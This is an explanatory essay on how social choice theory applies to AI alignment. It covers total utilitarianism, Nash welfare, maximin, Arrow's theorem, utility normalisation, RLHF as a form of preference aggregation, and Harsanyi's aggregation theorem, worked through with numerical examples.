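# Social Choice in AI Alignment: Total Utilitarianism and the Other Ways to Combine People's Preferences

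## What it means to combine many people's preferences

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one collective decision. The Marquis de Condorcet worked on it in the 1780s as a theory of voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. One system serves many people who want different things, so whoever builds it has to combine their preferences, and every way of doing so favours some people over others.

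The most common way to combine people's preferences, at least in theoretical work, is to represent each person's preferences with numbers and maximise the total. This is a moral position called total utilitarianism, though people who use the sum often don't call it that. Alternatives include maximising the average, giving priority to the worse off, multiplying the numbers instead of adding them, and using voting rules that need no numbers.

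### Users who disagree

Suppose a person writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, measures how far people differ over such replies. The study covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and picked one of four replies to each. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts: traditional against secular values, or an emphasis on security against an emphasis on self-expression.

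In all five countries the typical person scored near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The English replies of the 21 language models in the study, however, were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of the people scored in that range. The researchers deliberately showed people replies that differed, so the study measures how much people disagree when given a real contrast, not how often ordinary requests produce one.

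Any reply the chatbot gives to the message about loss settles the disagreement in some way. A religious answer suits one group and a secular answer the other. A mild answer that avoids the subject favours compromise and gives both groups less than they wanted. Picking at random gives each group its way part of the time. Developers can let users adjust the system, but users who change nothing still get the default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The company accepted that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone, but it also found a good deal of agreement. On average, participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked replies by OpenAI's written rules for its systems. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These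 results depend on one model's reading of the rules, but they suggest that the choice of a combining rule matters much more for some requests than for others.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in the same project had rated and written for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, there was support both for leaving out religious commentary and for including the relevant Islamic context. For a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued, there was support both for a clear moral objection and for a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The researchers scored a model's reply by taking each criterion it met, multiplying that criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, and adding up the results. They note that other ways of aggregating would give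 other scores. Their scores agreed with the crowd's averaged ranking on about three quarters of the pairs of replies, but with individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. The difference comes partly from noise and partly from raters whose preferences differed from the crowd's.

### From preferences to numbers

In this theory, a preference is a ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard definition, in which the ranking must be complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one collective choice. Majority voting is an aggregation rule that needs only rankings.

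Rankings leave out how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Two people may both rank A above B above C, while one finds B nearly as good as A and the other finds it nearly as bad as C. A utility function captures this difference with a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles.

Gambles also determine the numbers. Suppose someone likes A best and C least, and must choose between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. They take the gamble when p is close to 1 and B when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, they are indifferent. If A's utility is set at 1 and C's at 0, B's utility is that p. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, there are utilities for which the gamble the person prefers always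 has the higher expected utility. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, is that a point of indifference like the one above exists. The fourth, independence, is that mixing the same third prospect into both of two gambles never changes which one the person prefers.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives numbers that represent exactly the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. This is harmless for one person, but it becomes a problem when different people's utilities are added together.

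### Three people, three policies

Suppose three people share an AI assistant, and its developer must choose one of three policies for how it behaves. The table gives each person's utility under each policy, and three ways of combining those utilities.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | **168** | 3 |
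| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The numbers represent preferences over gambles of the kind just described. Person 1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, since two thirds of 10 plus one third of 4 is 8. The gambles alone don't establish that different people's numbers share a common scale and a common zero, but we assume for now that they do, so that a two-point gain is the same size for everybody.

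A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number, or one ranking, for the group. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "welfare function" refers to a single person's utilities, and the rule is called a "social welfare functional.") Nearly every welfare function that people defend satisfies the Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. A stronger version also requires the group to count it as an improvement when one person gains and nobody loses.

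The principle is hard to object to, and it would rule out a fourth policy worth (7, 6, 2), because all three people prefer B. But it can't settle the choice among A, B and C. Persons 1 and 2 rank them in that order and person 3 ranks them in reverse, so the three people never all agree on which of two policies is better.

Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of utilities, with each person weighted equally and every extra person's utility added in. Here that is A, because moving from A to B would take two points each from persons 1 and 2 and give two to person 3, a net loss of two. This result depends on the equal weights. If person 3 counted three times as much as each of the others, B would be ahead of A by 24 to 22.

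Multiplying the utilities makes B the best policy. The product, known as Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, depends on proportional changes, and moving from A to B triples person 3's utility while reducing each of the others' by about a fifth. The maximin rule ranks policies by the utility of the worst-off person. It selects C, where nobody has less than 4, even though persons 1 and 2 could each have about twice as much under another policy. A majority vote, which ignores the sizes of the utilities, would choose A by two to one.

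The three columns on the right come from the same nine numbers, so missing information doesn't explain why they differ. A person who prefers C to A can be right about what everyone in the example wants and how badly they want it. Defending the sum requires claiming that a gain of two points matters equally whoever receives it, and no survey of the three people could confirm that claim about fairness. There are arguments for each rule, some of them strong, but they rely on added premises about morality or rational choice. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) draw the same conclusion for AI systems, that choosing the procedure is "a normative decision in its own right" and not a neutral technical step.

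Using rankings instead of utilities doesn't remove the difficulty. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known rules produce different winners from the same ballots. C wins under the Borda count, which gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second. A wins under instant runoff, which removes the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares the candidates two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, drops the narrowest majority.

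### Total and average

Some writers propose maximising average utility instead of the total. The two rules rank options the same way when every option has the same number of people. Here, dividing the totals of 20, 18 and 12 by three leaves their order unchanged. The rankings can differ when an option changes how many people exist. If a fourth person with a utility of 2 is added to policy B and the others are unaffected, the total rises from 18 to 20 but the average falls from 6 to 5, so the addition is an improvement under total utilitarianism and a loss under the average rule. Critical-level rules subtract a fixed amount from each person's utility before adding up, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its utility is above that amount. With the level set at 3, adding the fourth person makes the outcome worse.

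### Whose preferences, and how anyone finds them out

The table assumed that there were three people and that somebody knew their utilities. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the decisions behind such a table into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

Standing, or whose preferences count, can matter more than the choice of rule. Without person 3, the sum, the product and the minimum in the example all favour A, so the rules disagree only when that person is counted. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car, which will go faster if it learns how to drive from its occupants than if it also takes account of the people who breathe its exhaust. One study that Baum cites found a 13% variation in energy use per mile depending on how the car drives. Children, future generations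 and animals are harder to include because they can't easily answer a survey.

The result depends on how preferences are measured and which options people are given, as well as on how the preferences are combined. A developer who asks only for rankings will never learn that person 1 finds B nearly as good as A. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate four replies to a prompt by the usual independent random sampling, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no reply on the traditional side, or none on the security side. An annotator who wanted such a reply could not choose it, and the data would record a preference for the best available reply. Standard training methods then failed to learn those preferences, even from replies that 21 different models had produced. Asking a single model for four replies that represent diverse values worked much better.

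Baum argues that designers must settle all of this at the outset rather than leave it to the AI. A process can revise its own membership or rules only through a procedure that somebody set up first. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum seems right that some starting choice is unavoidable, but the argument doesn't show how much a well-designed process could later correct.

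### How language models learn from comparisons

The most widely used method for fitting language models to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every reply a score r. In the usual version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). The developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

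This procedure makes no reference to welfare or voting. Its formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true score. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really want different things, fitting one score to all of them aggregates their preferences, and under idealised conditions it ranks replies just as the Borda count does. Conitzer and colleagues call this form of aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed".

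If 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply to the message about loss and 40% prefer the religious one, and these are the only two replies compared, the fitted gap between their scores is about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn and chose the secular reply six times in ten, so the scores don't show whether a minority firmly wanted something else. Optimisation then enlarges the difference. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, the odds between two replies are multiplied by e raised to the product of the score gap and a strength setting, which is higher when the penalty for drifting is weaker. If the two replies start out equally likely and the setting is 10, the trained model gives the secular reply about 98% of the time.

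## Comparing one person's utility with another's

Deciding whether the 40% who preferred the religious reply cared more than the other 60% requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The example of the three policies assumed that this was possible. Without that assumption, which policy has the greatest sum, product or minimum depends on arbitrary choices about how to assign numbers to each person's preferences. Many economists have therefore tried to work from rankings alone, which require no comparison between people. Arrow's theorem of 1951, the main result on how far that approach can go, is discouraging.

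### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail with only three people and three options. Suppose they rank policies X, Y and Z like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, persons 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so each policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small regularities in people's preferences can make cycles much rarer.

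Arrow asked whether any other rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking would do better. He required five things of it:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** the group's ranking is complete and transitive, so it contains no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
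- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

He proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except ordering. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. In the encyclopedia's example, with 15 people and four options, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One person, who ranks the options y, x, z, w, then submits the ballot x, y, w, z instead. Everyone's ballot still has x and z in the same order as before, but x now wins by 52 to 51. That person prefers x to z and so benefits from the false ballot.

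Some writers defend the Borda count's use of the other options. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences in AI systems, describes a weaker independence condition that the count does meet, under which the choice between two options may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives a reason for counting the options in between. A utilitarian who knows only rankings has no grounds for thinking one step down a ranking is larger than another, so treating all steps as equal is a sensible guess at utilities. It can still be a bad guess, as in the earlier example, where Person 1 loses two points between A and B and four between B and C.

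Another solution is to give up universal domain. Suppose the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles and that the median person's favourite wins. But preferences about chatbots may not fit on one line, since the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed varied along two dimensions of values.

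### Strength of preference without comparison

Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework so that a rule could use people's utility functions. He proved that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem if different people's utilities remain non-comparable.

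Under independence, the rule can use only two numbers per person when it ranks two options. Person 1's utilities for A and B are 10 and 8. Multiplying all of that person's utilities by 50 and subtracting 400 turns these into 100 and 0 without changing any preference, and similar rescaling could turn them into any two numbers with the first larger. The size of the gap between them therefore carries no information. A utility function does contain information about strength of preference, for example that B lies two thirds of the way from C to A for person 1, but stating it takes three options. With only two, the rule can use only the order in which each person ranks them, so Arrow's theorem applies as before.

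Giving everyone a common zero doesn't help either, if the position of that zero is arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved this in general in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Suppose we may multiply each person's utilities by a separate number, but may add a constant only if we add the same one for everybody. If we halve person 3's utilities, add 20 to everyone's, double person 3's, and subtract 20 from everyone's, persons 1 and 2 are back where they started, but person 3's utilities have all gone up by 20. We can therefore still shift one person's zero alone, so requiring the same constant for everybody rules nothing out.

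Arrow's theorem therefore shows mainly that fair collective choice needs more information, rather than that it is impossible. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that richer information about utilities is the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

### What each rule has to compare

Policy A gave persons 1, 2 and 3 utilities of (10, 9, 1), policy B gave them (8, 7, 3) and policy C gave them (4, 4, 4). The next table shows which policy is best under each rule after various changes to those numbers.

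| Change | Greatest sum | Greatest product | Greatest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Multiply person 3's utilities by 10 | C | B | A |
| Add 20 to person 3's utilities | A | A | A |
| Take the square root of everyone's utilities | B | B | C |

The first two changes leave every person's preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. Multiplying person 3's utilities by 10 makes them 10, 30 and 40. The sums become 29, 45 and 48, so C moves from last place to first. Under the minimum, C falls from first place to last, because person 3 is no longer the worst off and the lowest utilities are now 9, 7 and 4. All three products grow tenfold, so B stays ahead.

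Adding 20 to each of person 3's original utilities makes them 21, 23 and 24. Each sum rises by 20, so A still has the highest. The products become 1,890, 1,288 and 384, and A overtakes B because moving from A to B now raises person 3's utility by only about a tenth instead of tripling it. A again has the highest minimum.

Taking square roots, by contrast, changes how people would choose between gambles, but it preserves every judgment about who is better off than whom, across both people and policies. The minimum still selects C, while the sum now selects B, by 7.21 to 7.16.

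The sum thus requires comparing people's gains, so a point must be the same size for everyone, but each person's zero can be anywhere. The minimum requires judging whether one person is better off than another, but not by how much. The product requires a meaningful zero for each person, such as a poverty line, but no common unit. A majority vote requires none of this and chooses A in every row.

### From comparisons to rules

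Economists in the 1970s started instead from the comparisons available and asked which rules could use them consistently. The table summarises their answers, each of which also depends on conditions explained below.

| What is comparable between people | Changes that lose no information | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship |
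| Gains | One multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Sum |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Leximin |
| Gains and levels | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Sum or leximin |
| Proportional changes from a fixed zero | Separate multipliers, no constants | Product |

To derive the sum, d'Aspremont and Gevers assume independence, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap places. Like the other theorems, theirs also assumes that the rule gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of utilities.

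The example shows why these conditions are enough. Anonymity makes utilities of (2, 7, 0) exactly as good as (0, 7, 2), since persons 1 and 3 have only swapped places. If only gains are comparable, we can add 8 to person 1's utilities and 1 to person 3's without changing the ranking. So (10, 7, 1) is exactly as good as (8, 7, 3), which is policy B. Policy A gives (10, 9, 1), which is better than (10, 7, 1) for person 2 and the same for the others, so A is better than B by the strong Pareto principle. The same steps work for any two options, and the one with the greater sum always ranks higher. Roberts notes that without anonymity, people's gains may count with different weights.

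This is a real argument for the sum, but much of its force comes from excluding information about how well off each person is. A planner who can compare only gains cannot know that person 3 is badly off, and so cannot give that person priority. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the assumption about information builds in the sum's lack of concern for how utility is distributed.

The assumption also requires more than knowing whose gain or loss is larger. Suppose a change helps person 1 more than it hurts person 2, and hurts person 2 more than it hurts person 3. The total might still rise or fall. Roberts proves that if a rule could use only the order of people's gains between the two options being compared, then under Arrow's other conditions it would have to add up the utilities of just two people and ignore everyone else. Applying the sum to larger groups requires the ratios of people's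 gains. A planner can find those only by comparing the gains with those from further options, such as one that gives person 2 a gain exactly equal to person 3's loss.

If utility levels can be compared between people but gains cannot, the result is leximin, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive it from the same conditions plus separability and minimal equity. Separability means that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking. Minimal equity excludes only leximax, which favours the best-off person and breaks ties by the next best-off.

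Suppose a change affects two people, raising one from 1 to 3 and lowering the other, who is better off, from 10 to 8. If only the order of levels is meaningful, this conflict is equivalent to one in which the first person rises from 1 to 1.01 and the second falls from 1,000 to 2. A rule must treat all such conflicts alike, so it must always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. Minimal equity rules out always favouring the better-off person. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) showed that if a rule based on levels is equitable in this sense whenever all but two people are indifferent, then, given independence and unrestricted utilities, it is equitable in the same sense in every case. This holds even when a tiny gain for one person means large losses for thousands of others. Leximin's extreme priority for the worst off, like the sum's indifference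 to distribution, comes partly from missing information about people's utilities.

*Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) surveys the results of allowing both kinds of comparison. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, for three or more people, the only rules that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity are leximin and those that follow the sum of utilities except perhaps in ties. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that adding continuity rules out everything but the sum. Continuity means that a tiny change in utilities can't abruptly reverse a ranking. Leximin violates it, since it ranks utilities of (10, 9, 3.99) below policy C and (10, 9, 4) above it.

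The choice between two opposed views of fairness depends here on continuity. Someone who thinks that the worst off should come first may not mind the abrupt reversals that continuity rules out. Separability matters just as much, because Roberts showed in 1980 that rules without it can mix the average and the minimum. In the example, B comes out best if the minimum gets a weight between a quarter and two thirds and the average gets the rest.

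Even these mixtures have a limitation, which Roberts illustrates with two people. If utilities of (10, 10) are as good as (8, 14), they must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because shrinking or stretching everyone's scale around 10 loses no information. Concern about inequality therefore can't grow as inequality gets worse, unless the scale has a zero with a fixed meaning.

If each person's utility has a fixed zero but there is no common unit, utilities can be combined by multiplying them. Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* that if all utilities are positive, the only rules that satisfy continuity and strong Pareto raise each person's utility to some positive power and multiply the results. Anonymity makes the powers equal, which gives Nash welfare. If one person's utility is zero, the product is zero however much anyone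 else gains, and Weymark and Tsui proved that no rule meets their conditions once zero or negative utilities are possible. Someone also has to choose where the zero is. Theories of bargaining set it at what each person gets if there is no agreement, so the result depends on that fallback.

All these results assume independence and a Pareto condition, which in their usual combination imply that only utilities can affect the ranking. Sen objected with a pair of cases that d'Aspremont retells. In one, a tax lowers a rich person's utility from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the other, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and drops from 10 to 8, while a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight and rises from 4 to 7. The utilities are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only utilities must approve of both changes or neither. People who approve of the tax but not the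 accident need information about motives or rights, which none of these rules can use.

The theorems are more useful for showing what a developer commits to by adopting a rule than for arguing for one rule over another, because better information about utilities allows more rules. According to Nebel (2024), the most informative scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare has a common unit and a fixed zero. On such a scale, the sum, leximin and the product (for positive utilities) are all well defined, as are rules that give people more priority the worse off they are.

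### Where comparisons could come from

The meaning of a comparison between people's utilities depends on what utility is. If utility is pleasure, each person has access only to their own. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, the preferences alone don't determine a common scale. Comparisons therefore need some other basis, and economists have tried several.

In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed counting the smallest differences a person can notice. If one person can distinguish ten steps between two options and another only three, the first person's preference counts for more. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa replied with an example of two voters and a hundred candidates. The first voter cares about a single issue and sorts the candidates into "for" and "against". The second ranks all hundred, with the first voter's choice at the bottom. The second voter's preference then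 spans 99 steps and the first voter's only one, so the second always wins, although the first may feel far more strongly. Yew-Kwang Ng later argued that people's thresholds for noticing differences are quite similar, but that wouldn't explain why a noticeable step should matter equally for everyone.

Another approach is to ask people to imagine whether they would rather be person 1 under policy C or person 3 under policy B. Each judge's answers compare levels of utility, but judges will disagree. Elisha Pazner showed that combining their rankings under conditions like Arrow's again produces a dictator, here a judge whose ethical opinions override everyone else's.

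Rough comparisons may be enough for many decisions. Sen remarked that we have no great difficulty accepting that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. He proposed ranking options by their sums when every reasonable choice of scales gives the same answer, and leaving them unranked otherwise. In the example, A has the greatest sum as long as a point for person 3 counts for less than a point for person 1 and a point for person 2 combined. If persons 1 and 2 are on the same scale, person 3's points would have to count more than twice as much for B to win, and more than seven times as much for C. A developer who knew only that the three scales were roughly similar could still be confident that A has the greatest sum.

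### Putting everyone on one scale

If nobody will make even a rough judgment, a formula can produce a common scale from each person's own utilities. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. In the example, B is then worth 0.67 to person 1, 0.6 to person 2 and 0.67 to person 3. The sums are 2 for A, 1.93 for B and 1 for C.

This method rewards exaggeration. Person 3 likes C best and A least, and could claim that B is just as good as C. That raises B's total to 2.27, so B wins, which person 3 prefers to A. Person 1 can respond by claiming that B is as bad as C, which lowers B's total to 1.6, and A wins again. People who report moderate scores give up influence, so those who understand this will report only zeros and ones. The method then becomes approval voting, in which each person marks the options they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. Approval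 voting is a respectable rule, but it discards the strengths of preference that the utilities were supposed to capture.

Variance normalisation instead rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for it in 2013 on geometric grounds. Exaggerating now has a drawback, because if a person moves a middling option to an extreme, their scores spread more widely and the formula shrinks them all. When person 3 claims that B is as good as C, the gap between person 3's scores for C and A falls from 2.41 to 2.12. Honest reporting is the best strategy if everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

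That condition often fails, most obviously when people can guess how others will vote. If the three policies are treated as equally likely, honest reports give totals of 0.87 for A and 0.70 for B. But if person 3 knew the other two reports, they could still make the false claim about B and win, by 1.14 to 0.79. The problem extends beyond these two formulas. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when any of three or more options can win, every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards a false ballot.

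Both formulas also violate independence, since the scale depends on which options are on the list. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the winner by including a very bad option. For example, we can add a fourth policy, D, worth (0, 4, 1). Everyone prefers B to D, so D cannot win. But D is so bad for person 1 that their range grows from 6 points to 10, and the difference between A and B becomes a smaller share of it. B now beats A by 2.07 to 2 under range normalisation, and variance normalisation also switches from A to B.

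The deeper objection is that such a formula rests on an undefended ethical assumption. Range normalisation treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally important for everybody, so a user whose worst outcome is an irritating tone has the same claim on the system as one whose worst outcome is dangerous medical advice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that scaling by best and worst may be a workable way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, but that it is unattractive. It would count a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, once each has what they want. Variance normalisation uses an average spread instead of the gap, and it also requires somebody to specify how likely each option is.

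In the example, range normalisation divides person 1's utilities by 6 and person 3's by 3, so an original point for person 3 now counts twice as much as one for person 1. This discards information if the original numbers were comparable, and otherwise it amounts to an assumption about whose gains are large. Under total utilitarianism, a developer should weight everyone equally, but equal weighting has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. John Harsanyi's argument that a rational planner must add up utilities does not settle which units to use.

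## Harsanyi's argument that a rational planner must add up utilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities. Earlier utilitarians had mostly taken the sum for granted. Jeremy Bentham told readers to add up an action's good and bad effects on everyone, but never explained why they should add them instead of combining them in some other way, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi derived the sum from assumptions about how people ought to choose between gambles. His argument concerns a planner, meaning a government, developer, AI system or anyone else who ranks options on behalf of a group.

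### The three premises

Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem assumes the following:

- **Rational individuals:** each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so each person maximises expected utility.
- **Rational planner:** the planner's preferences between gambles meet the same four conditions.
- **Pareto principle for gambles:** if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If somebody prefers the first gamble and everyone else finds it at least as good, the planner prefers it too.

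The planner must then rank gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ is person 1's utility and a₁ is the weight it gets. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) separates the two halves of the Pareto premise. The half about indifference is enough to produce a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative. The other half lets us choose weights that are all positive.

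The third premise, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto, applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out. The theorem also assumes that the group's membership is fixed and that everyone, including the planner, agrees on the probabilities. Unlike the theorems about comparability, it needs only one set of individual preferences, so it does not need Arrow's independence condition.

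### Why the sum follows

The proof is easiest to see with two people. Each gamble is a point on a graph, with person 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis. An outcome worth 9 to person 1 and 1 to person 2 is at (9, 1). A coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected utility of 5, so it is at (5, 5), halfway along the line between them. Other probabilities give the other points on that line.

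If two gambles are at the same point, both people are indifferent between them, so the planner must be indifferent too. The planner's utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can picture it as the height of a surface above the graph. Because the planner maximises expected utility, it values a coin flip at the average of its two possible results. A coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is at (5, 5), so the height there must be halfway between the heights at those two points. The same holds for every pair of points and every probability, so the surface can't curve. It is a plane, and its height is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b. The Pareto premise makes the plane rise in both directions, so the weights a₁ and a₂ are both positive. The reasoning is the same with more people, though the graph needs more dimensions.

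Suppose another policy gives both people 5 for certain. Both are indifferent between that policy and the coin flip, so the planner must be too. Suppose also that the planner considers (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good, since they differ only in who gets what. The coin flip is then exactly as good as either of them, so a certain 5 for each person is no better than 9 for one and 1 for the other. Anyone who thinks the equal outcome is better has to reject one of the premises.

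### The missing weights

The theorem supports only a weighted sum of utilities, while total utilitarianism requires equal weights. Policies A, B and C from the earlier example gave three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), (8, 7, 3) and (4, 4, 4). A had the highest sum with equal weights, and B had the highest when person 3's weight was tripled. A planner who gives person 3 eight times the weight of each other person chooses C, which scores 40, compared with 39 for B and 27 for A. Planners with any of these weights satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, so the theorem doesn't determine which policy is best.

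Harsanyi's argument does rule out letting the weights vary with the options. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that when a system can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy (one where no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another) maximises some weighted sum. So a planner who multiplies utilities also maximises a weighted sum in any particular decision. But the weights that fit that planner's choices change with the set of options, while Harsanyi's planner must keep the same weights throughout.

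A requirement to treat everyone alike wouldn't settle the weights, because any planner who meets the premises can claim to use an unweighted sum by choosing convenient units for each person's utility. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that the argument establishes at most weighted utilitarianism.

Nebel describes a more positive view, from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods*, on which the weights themselves are the comparisons between people. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that it is larger. This gives the theorem a common scale without further measurement. However, it also makes equal weighting true by definition, so requiring equal weights no longer constrains a planner who favours some people. The planner who counts person 3 eight times could say that person 3's gains are eight times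 as large.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument, first published in 1953, that produces equal weights directly. A moral judgment should be impartial, and one way to be impartial is to imagine having the same chance of being each member of society. A rational person in that position would choose the policy with the highest expected utility. With three people, you have a one-in-three chance of being each of them, so the expected utility is 6.67 for policy A, 6 for B and 4 for C. A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's description of the result as "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". For a fixed group, the mean ranks policies in the same order as the total.

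The weights are equal because the imaginary chooser has an equal chance of being each person, but the argument relies on comparisons between people from the start. To work out that A is worth 6.67, the chooser has to put all three people's lives on a single scale, and different choosers may disagree about how to do that.

Morality may also not be the same as self-interest combined with ignorance. People may take risks with their own prospects that they would hesitate to impose on somebody else. Under policy A, the imaginary chooser accepts a one-in-three chance of getting 1, but person 3 gets 1 for certain without having accepted that gamble. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin instead.

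### When everyone prefers the riskier policy

The Aggregation Theorem is most persuasive when we see what can go wrong without it. Suppose an AI system serves two people and can follow one of two policies. Policy S gives each of them a utility of 4. Under policy R, a coin flip decides which of them gets 9 and which gets 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
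| S | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| R, if heads | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| R, if tails | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| R, expected utilities | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Both people prefer R, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5 instead of 4, and adding their utilities also favours R. But if the system applies maximin to the final outcomes, it chooses S, because R leaves somebody with 1 however the coin lands. Multiplying the utilities in each final outcome also favours S, by 16 to 9. Maximin and multiplication therefore both lead the system to impose a policy that everyone it serves would vote against.

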